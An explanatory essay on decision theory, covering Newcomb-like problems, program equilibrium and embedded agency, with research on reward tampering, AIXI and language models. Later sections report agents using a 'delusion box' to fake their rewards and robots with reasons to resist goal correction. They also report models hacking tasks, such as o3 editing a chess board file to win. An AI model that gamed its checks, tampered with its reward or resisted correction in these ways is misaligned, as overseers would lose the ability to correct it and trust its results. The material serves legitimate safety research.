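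*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes Newcomb's problem as follows. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already come and gone. She put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left it empty otherwise.

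| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that it dominates taking only box B, because it pays $1,000 more whatever B contains. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version in which a friend has looked inside box B. Whatever she saw, she would want you to take both.

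The argument for one box uses expected value. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, then:

$$EU(\text{one box}) = q \times 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad EU(\text{two boxes}) = (1-q) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing pays $990,000 on average and two-boxing pays $11,000. One-boxing has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

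Both arguments compare expected payoffs, but they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the action, so the agent picks the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory uses the probability of each outcome under an intervention that sets the action, as the agent at the fork could have done, so changing the action changes only what it causes. Since the boxes' contents are already fixed, a causal agent takes both boxes.

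Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third option, functional decision theory. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, they argue, a good predictor works out the same function that the agent works out when it decides. The agent should therefore ask which output of that function would have the best results, counting its results everywhere. With *V* for the payoff and *do* for an intervention, the three theories maximize:

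$$\text{Evidential: } E(V \mid a) \qquad \text{Causal: } E(V \mid do(a)) \qquad \text{Functional: } E(V \mid do(\text{function outputs } a))$$

### Changing one feature at a time

The other cases in the family each change one feature of Newcomb's problem, which helps to show what each theory responds to.

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B. The causal agent defects because her choice doesn't affect her twin's. The evidential and functional agents cooperate.

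The smoking lesion problem replaces the predictor with a disease. In this imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion (invented figures). Then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer. Under evidential decision theory, smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining is worth $892,000, so the agent refrains to avoid evidence that she will get cancer, even though refraining does nothing to prevent it. The causal agent smokes. The functional agent also smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision.

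Some evidential theorists reply that the agent can feel how much she wants to smoke. Once she knows that, she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares note that this defence also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Even by the standards of causal decision theory, Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, as a test using precommitment shows. A causal agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its prediction will do so, because binding herself causes the predictor to fill the box. She will refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that has no effect on her health.

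In the transparent version, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor fills B if she expects the agent to take only B on seeing that both are full. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, as the causal agent does, because her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the money is there. The functional agent still takes only B.

Parfit's hitchhiker, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if convinced she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once there, causal and evidential agents see nothing to gain by paying. The driver usually foresees this and leaves them behind. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, agents disposed to pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $990,000 for agents disposed to refuse.

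| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Transparent boxes | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse to pay | refuse to pay | pay |

### Whether the cases are rigged

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, used the question as the title of a 1981 paper. He replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. He argued that a two-boxer who finds B empty has still taken all the money available, and that she isn't to blame for a situation in which people like her get less.

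Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone can rig a problem against any theory. A mind reader could pay only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make it rational to choose that way. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds to whether someone takes one box, whatever her reasons. They admit that the definition is informal and has trouble with some cases. For example, if a game punishes anyone who acts as a particular agent following functional decision theory would, that agent always loses and others may win, even though the outcome depends only on behaviour.

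They also discuss a case where nobody gets a reward for being irrational. Death predicts perfectly whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will meet her there. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin, and letting it decide where she goes would give her a 50% chance of escape. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her. A causal agent who thinks she is about equally likely to go to either city also treats Death's location as a coin toss that is independent of her choice. She therefore thinks she already has a 50% chance of escape and doesn't buy the coin. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists deny that their theory gets such cases wrong.

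In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the definition of fairness begs the question. In Newcomb's problem the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which a causal theorist will say is outside the agent's control. He adds that it isn't clear which agents do better. Among people who see a million dollars in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with more. Agents who follow functional decision theory do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box.

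Schwarz also describes a case in which functional agents do worse even by that broader count. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make his life miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So he has children and is miserable, while a causal agent in his position has none and is happier.

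Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build agents that cooperate is to give them different goals. A causal agent who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says situations like it practically never arise.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a more extreme version of the transparent-box problem. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she simulated you and predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. MacAskill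 thinks any acceptable theory must at least recommend the better outcome when the agent knows exactly what each option leads to.

Demski replied that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. Evaluated before the prediction, a disposition to take the left box saves the agent $100 almost every time and leads to burning to death with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, which is worthwhile unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. This makes the disposition look sensible, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's point about the person who is already looking at the bomb.

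Another commenter noticed that MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulated person sees an empty left box, you can plan to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one has a bomb in it. The predictor will then almost always leave out the bomb, and if she errs, you pay $100 and live. So in this version functional decision theory also recommends the right box when you see a bomb. It recommends taking the left box despite the bomb only if the simulated person sees a bomb too.

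### Whether the cases are possible

A perfect predictor may be impossible, but Newcomb's problem needs only one that is slightly better than chance. MacAskill points out that the predictor could do that well without modelling anyone's reasoning, for instance by going on nationality if Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box.

A transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor can be contradictory if we word it carelessly. Suppose the predictor fills B exactly when the agent will take one box, and the agent plans to take both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty. Then no prediction can be right. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this contradiction by having the predictor predict only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes.

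MacAskill's example of the Scots raises a different problem for functional decision theory. A predictor who looks only at nationality isn't working out the agent's decision function, so the theory seems to recommend taking both boxes against her but only one against a predictor who runs a simulation, even though the odds and payoffs may be the same. If we imagine a series of predictors, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, the recommendation would flip at some point. Demski suggested that the theory's defenders could accept two-boxing against a predictor who uses nationality. MacAskill answers that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

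He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator displays the same digits as ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative".

The most serious objection is the difficulty from the five-and-ten problem again. A functional agent has to suppose that her decision function gives an output it doesn't give, which is mathematically impossible. Schwarz points out that mathematicians accept whatever follows from an impossible supposition, so reasoning as they do, we would conclude that box B is both empty and full and contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their formula works only if someone supplies a diagram of what depends on the function's output, and that they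 have no general method for drawing one.

### When experts dispute the answer

Everyone agrees that the victim in the Yale shooting problem dies and that ten dollars is better than five, so a method that gives another answer has failed. Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31% favoured one box and 39% favoured two, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by about three to two in both 2009 and 2020.

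A case like Newcomb's problem can't refute a theory by itself, since each side regards the other's answer as the mistake, but it can help explain why the theories disagree. They agree whenever everything that varies with the agent's action is an effect of that action. Newcomb's problem doesn't meet this condition, so we can trace the disagreement to what each theory holds fixed when the agent imagines acting differently.

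Pairs of cases can also test the intuitions that people use as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, although the two problems have the same structure. They suggest this is because dying in the desert is a more striking image, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. If so, the intuitions depend partly on the way the story is told.

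MacAskill thinks part of the dispute is about what we are evaluating. We can ask which action is best now, or which kind of agent it is best to be. He would answer both questions by causal standards, and say that defecting can be the right act even when it is best to be a cooperative person. This explains how both sides can accept all the calculations and still disagree. It also means someone designing an agent may reasonably choose a disposition that a causal theorist would call irrational at the moment of choice.

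### Programs that read each other

If the agent is a computer program, a predictor can simply read its code. Game theorists have studied what happens when two programs can both do this before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
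|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both players defect and get 1. Suppose instead that each person submits a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different program.

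The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both people submit it, both get 2, and anyone who switches to another program gets at most 1. But this equilibrium is fragile, because if someone adds an irrelevant comment to one of the programs, the two no longer match and both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

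When FairBot meets another FairBot, both programs cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates", and write □ for "it is provable that", as before.

1. If □A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. So □A → B.
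2. In the same way, □B → A.
3. Suppose □(A and B). Then □A and □B.
4. So A and B are both true. (From 1, 2 and 3)
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only logic and the code of the programs, so the proof system can carry them out. It therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".
7. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, so they can be written in different programming languages. But by the same theorem, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, would defect against itself. FairBot cooperates with itself because cooperation is the action for which it needs a proof. The agent with the two bills took the five for a similar reason.

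FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore built PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom to prove that FairBot would find no proof that the always-defecting program cooperates, and so would defect against it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

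These programs search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch showed that a limited search is enough. Write □ₙ for "there is a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. His theorem is:

$$\text{If } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \text{ then for some } \hat{k}, \;\vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\; p(k)$$

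The symbol ⊢ means "the system proves". The limit *f*(*k*) has to grow fast enough as *k* increases, and for efficient proof systems it only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "a FairBot that searches proofs of up to *k* characters cooperates with its copy". If there is a proof of *p*(*k*) within the limit, the FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes *p*(*k*) true. The condition therefore holds, and every FairBot with a large enough limit cooperates with its copy. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question, and none got it right for a valid reason.

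Critch also proved a version for programs that aren't copies. Roughly, any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate do cooperate with each other, if both search limits are large enough. But the theorem doesn't make such programs practical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length and real opponents may not show their code.

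Critch regards these programs as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so by causal reasoning each should have printed "defect" and got 3. But a FairBot can't defect while its opponent cooperates, because the opponent cooperates only after proving that the first FairBot will cooperate too.

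A causal theorist can accept everything about this equilibrium. Submitting a program causes the other program to respond to it, so a causal agent would be willing to submit FairBot. The dispute is only about what the program should do once it is running, just as the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to choose after the prediction has been made.

### Tests on learning systems

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In 2021 James Bell and colleagues studied such agents in Newcomb-like environments, where the reward can depend on the agent's policy (its probabilities of taking each action) as well as on the action it takes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that agents that learn a value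 for each action can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, those that still look best to an agent that expects to follow them. Such agents may never settle on the policy that earns the most.

A small version of Newcomb's problem shows why. Box A holds $1, box B holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor can read the agent's policy perfectly. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, box B is full with probability *p*, whichever action the agent takes that round. One-boxing then earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 1. Because two-boxing is always better by $1, the agent learns to do it more and more often and ends up earning $1 a round. Always one-boxing would earn it $10 a round. Garrabrant's agent with the bonus made the same mistake. If the predictor foresaw each individual action instead, the agent would learn that one-boxing pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1.

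Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on the same payoffs. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. With these payoffs, one-boxing is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that level and two-boxed below it.

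The experimenters had told the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compared whole policies instead of single actions. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether such an agent could discover that something is predicting it.

Their other experiments tested the worst-case rule more directly. In one, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the agent sometimes lost 1,000 when it chose the better machine. The experimenters made 99% of the worlds risky and gave a Bayesian agent the false belief that only 1% were. It suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to the world being risky. A Bayesian agent with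 the correct belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of questions that measures both how well a language model reasons about Newcomb-like problems and which decision theory its answers favour. They found that more capable models leaned more towards evidential decision theory. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, report that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Most decision theorists lean the other way. The trend doesn't show that those theorists are wrong, because a capable model's views could also come from its training data.

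Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models on a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and collected ten decisions at each level. If the other player makes the same move as you with probability *b* and otherwise defects, then under Critch's payoffs cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*b* and defecting has a payoff of 1. An evidential agent should therefore cooperate when *b* is above one half.

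When the experimenters didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With similarity scores, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its decisions, but stopped cooperating altogether as the score rose towards 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

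The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They hardly ever mentioned the total welfare of both players. The argument that a similar player would reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the responses.

The experimenters then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. When the score was the rate of agreement on moral questions, the models cooperated often and earned 1.73 on average, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. When it was the rate of agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the scores were low and the models earned only 1.02. But when the models judged their own similarity on that exam by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and earned 1.62.

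In another test, the experimenters told five of the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score is no evidence of how the other player will choose, so it gives no reason to cooperate, even under evidential decision theory. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized the score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

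## The anvil problem, the delusion box and self-modification

In a Newcomb-like problem, a predictor or a copy responds to what an agent will do but doesn't alter the agent's machinery. A real agent also has hardware that can break, sensors it may be able to tamper with, and code it may be able to rewrite. Most toy problems about these possibilities use AIXI or a close variant, even though no computer can run AIXI.

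Ring and Orseau argue in a footnote to *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that an uncomputable agent is useful for studying the limits of computable ones because only an uncomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy. A factory robot might wreck itself because its processor is too slow, but if an agent with unlimited computing power would do the same, the fault must lie in what it believes or wants. Like the infinite rotor in Norton's thought experiment, the ideal agent may still have faults that its limited counterparts don't share, so a failure of AIXI is only a reason to look for the same failure in limited agents.

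### The anvil problem

Imagine a robot in a laboratory that could drop an anvil on its own computer. The robot runs a cut-down version of AIXI, such as AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that such a robot has no good reason to leave the anvil alone. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each of the robot's hypotheses is a program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. The robot's own reasoning is outside all of these programs.
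2. When the robot plans, it assumes that it will choose the best available action at every future step. (Each "max" in AIXI's formula does this.)
3. So in every future it considers, it is still there to choose after the anvil falls. The camera may go dark and the arm may stop moving, but the choosing continues.
4. It can therefore judge the anvil only by the rewards that its hypotheses predict afterwards.
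5. It has never experienced its own destruction. A program that fits its whole past and then returns zeros forever after an anvil falls usually needs an extra rule, and each extra bit halves the program's weight.
6. So the robot has no particular reason to expect that dropping the anvil will cost it any reward.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot receives a reward of 0.5 per step and has 100 steps left, so leaving the anvil alone is worth 50. It estimates a 90% chance that dropping the anvil changes nothing, an 8% chance that it doubles the reward (perhaps because the camera was in the way), and a 2% chance that it ends the reward. Dropping the anvil is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 53, so the robot drops it and receives no further reward.

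If we swap the 8% and the 2%, dropping the anvil is worth only 47, and the robot leaves it alone. So whether the robot destroys itself depends on guesses that have nothing to do with what an anvil does to a computer.

Bensinger attributes the fault to the barrier between the agent and the world, not to a lack of computability. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) uses its title as the name for the open problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself, its data and its conclusions as parts of the physical world.

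The 2014 post is a dialogue in which Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, suggests letting some of the programs halt. A program that stops supplying experiences looks a lot like death. Bensinger answers that a program that reproduces the robot's past and then halts will be longer than some program that reproduces the same past and continues, so the robot will never strongly expect a halt.

AIXI as usually defined can represent something like death, contrary to Bensinger's claim that it cannot represent death at all. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains that AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because the interaction may end. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. Death then counts as a reward of zero from that point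 on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids death, but if we subtract 1 from every reward, it seeks death, because zero is now the best it can get. They also proved that the agent becomes surer of its survival the longer it lives, so Bensinger was right to doubt that it would estimate the danger sensibly.

### Learning from partial damage

Xia's best reply is that the robot could learn about its hardware from small injuries. Its programmers could hold a magnet to one fuse and let it discover that its right arm slows down. They could also lower its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil.

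*The Problem with AIXI* gives three answers to this:

- The robot learns to predict what its programmers consider deadly. If it faces a danger that they wouldn't notice, it expects no punishment and takes no care.
- Small, passing punishments don't teach it to fear a permanent loss of reward. If it suspects that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, jumping is a reasonable experiment.
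- It may notice that punishments come from a hand near a button, and infer that they will stop if the hand is gone.

These answers work against the proposal to train the agent by punishment, but less well against the proposal that it learn from the damage itself. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, a reader imagined a single AIXI agent running on machines in several cities. Whenever a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. If it earns reward in those cities, it should learn to protect the machines.

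The agent can't observe the loss of its last machine. It may infer that having none would be even worse than having one, or it may reason like people who believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind but death frees it. Which inference it makes depends on which program is shorter, and neither side of the discussion has shown which one is.

People have never experienced their own deaths either. One commenter remarked that small children would regularly maim themselves if their parents didn't stop them. Bensinger answers that people watch others die and conclude that the same could happen to them. An AIXI agent can watch an anvil crush its twin, but this is just another observation to it, and its own observations continue. Another reader proposed connecting several such agents so that each receives the others' observations and can see them turn to garbage when a machine breaks. The simplest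 explanation of all that data might treat every machine alike, including the agent's own. Bensinger conceded that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death, and nobody in the discussion proved whether it would.

### Successors that include themselves

The most direct way to remove the barrier is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, calls this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

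Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in about the simplest world possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. This is the pattern of repeated bits from Kusum's example. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict the pattern reliably, but an adversary has to choose those sequences, and the agent might never produce one itself. The failure also disappears if we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, since the agent then learns every deterministic world. In those worlds, at least, the failure comes from the missing probability and not from the agent being part of the world, though none of these theorems is about the anvil problem.

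Meulemans and colleagues see a different fault in joint AIXI, which is that it is probably too hard to compute to appear among its own hypotheses. Their agents avoid this by using reflective oracles. These agents' hypotheses cover actions as well as observations, so one hypothesis can describe a world in which the agent's actions stop following its plans once the anvil has fallen. To avoid the danger, the agent must still give that hypothesis enough weight before it tries the anvil.

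Another successor, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, but it begins by treating the two as independent, which is close to the assumption the anvil problem challenges. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and describes an agent that its environment computes, limits in time and space, and can modify. In the most extreme version, the agent is some of the bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and others devised for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses.

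### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They placed an imaginary device, the delusion box, between the agent and the world. At each step the agent picks an ordinary action and also writes a program *d* for the box. The world sends out an observation, the box applies *d* to it, and the agent sees only the result:

$$o_t^{\text{seen}} = d_t\big(o_t^{\text{world}}\big)$$

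At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists, and compare four variants of AIXI that differ in what they value.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing and *r* the average reward it would get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent therefore uses the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is two-thirds if the average reward is 0.5.

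The goal-seeking agent gets one point the first time its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that point. Suppose it would take ten steps to actually reach the goal and three to fake the right observations with the delusion box. The point would be worth 1/1,024 if the agent reached the goal and 1/8 if it used the box, so the agent prefers the box even if it gives the box only a 1% chance of existing.

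The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It has the box produce something monotonous and predicts that.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The delusion box shows only what the box's program produces, so the agent can't learn anything from it about the world behind the box. The agent therefore doesn't use the box consistently.

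Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments because they lacked rigorous proofs for some of them. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

All four agents compute their utility from what they observe, so that feature alone can't explain why three of them use the box. Those three can produce the observations they value by themselves, but the knowledge-seeking agent can't. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That conclusion goes well beyond this result, because an agent that can't fool itself may still do nothing that anyone wants. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours another solution, in which the agent computes its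 utility from a model of the world, and notes that this works only if the model is accurate.

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the world, where the world can overwrite it. In their simplest case, the only alternative to the original code is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original reinforcement-learning agent always sets the box to show a reward of 1, so it gets full reward exactly when its code is intact. It behaves like an agent whose only goal is to survive, and it still pays attention to the world, but only to avoid threats to its code.

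This is the reverse of the anvil problem, where a closely related agent has no reason to protect its hardware. Ring and Orseau's agent, unlike that one, can observe its own code, has hypotheses in which the world changes that code, and takes into account what the changed code would do. The contrast supports Bensinger's diagnosis that the barrier causes the trouble. Ring and Orseau did not remove the barrier completely, though, because the agent's code runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the world, where no anvil can reach it.

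### Rewriting one's own goal

In a companion paper from the same year, Orseau and Ring let the world read the agent's code, but only the agent could change it. In their "simpleton gambit", the agent can get as much as it could want, forever, by rewriting itself as a simpleton. The reinforcement-learning agent accepts. The knowledge-seeking agent also accepts if it gets information in return, even though it resists the delusion box. An agent that values only preserving its original code refuses.

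Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will normally protect its goals, because its later versions will do more to achieve a goal if they still have it. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues showed that whether this argument holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

A hypothetical mail robot gets one point for each letter it delivers and has time to deliver 100 letters. It could instead rewrite its goal so that it gets 1,000 points for standing still.

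| How the robot judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whichever goal it will have then | 100 | 1,000 | rewrite |
| By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 100 | 100 | indifferent |
| By its present goal, with a correct forecast of its behaviour | 100 | 0 | keep |

The second robot might rewrite its goal for a trivial reason, such as saving a little battery power. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents of the third kind, which foresee the effects of a change and judge them by their current goal.

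"Harmless" here means only that the agent keeps its current goal. If that goal is a high reward signal, the agent can keep it and still use the delusion box. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, the third robot has a reason to stop them from correcting it, since a robot with a new goal may deliver fewer letters.

The third robot also has to forecast what its rewritten self will do, which is hard when that self reasons as well as it does. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that approve a change to themselves only if they can prove the change is acceptable. Suppose the new version will also act only on proofs. To approve it, the old version would like to rely on the principle that whatever the new version proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out if both use the same formal system, just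 as it kept the bridge inspector from expressing general trust in her rule book. Fallenstein and Soares warn that if the agent's means of reasoning about successors are too strong, they become inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, while if they are too weak, it can't approve obviously good ones.

### From ideal agents to learning programs

In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny worlds, made of squares, for testing ordinary learning programs. One of them is a delusion box. An agent waters tomato plants, which dry out at random, and its reward depends on how many plants look watered. One square holds a bucket, and an agent standing there sees every plant as watered. A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the plants that are actually watered. The researchers trained two standard learning programs, which collected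 a lot of reward but did badly on the hidden score.

The failure doesn't require unlimited computing power. But the designers built this world to contain the shortcut and gave the agent no data it could use to tell a watered plant from one that only looks watered. A better learner with the same data and the same reward would have found the bucket sooner.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later divided such failures, which they call reward tampering, into two kinds. An agent can change the function that computes its reward, as the mail robot does, or the information fed into it, as the tomato agent does. They drew causal diagrams of different agent designs to see what each agent would have an incentive to influence.

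To counter the first kind of tampering, they recommend that the agent judge the future by its present reward function. It can then either forecast how a change to that function would affect its behaviour, like the third robot in the table, or ignore the possibility, like the second. Everitt and Hutter's group found the second robot's indifference useful, because a robot that plans as if its goal will never change has no reason to stop people from correcting that goal. Making the agent's reward depend on what it believes about the world can counter the second kind of tampering, because the agent then gains nothing by standing under a bucket if it knows what the bucket does.

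### Agents that game their scores

AI agents now work with real computers and files, and they sometimes find shortcuts that nobody built for them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Palisade in which language models had to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

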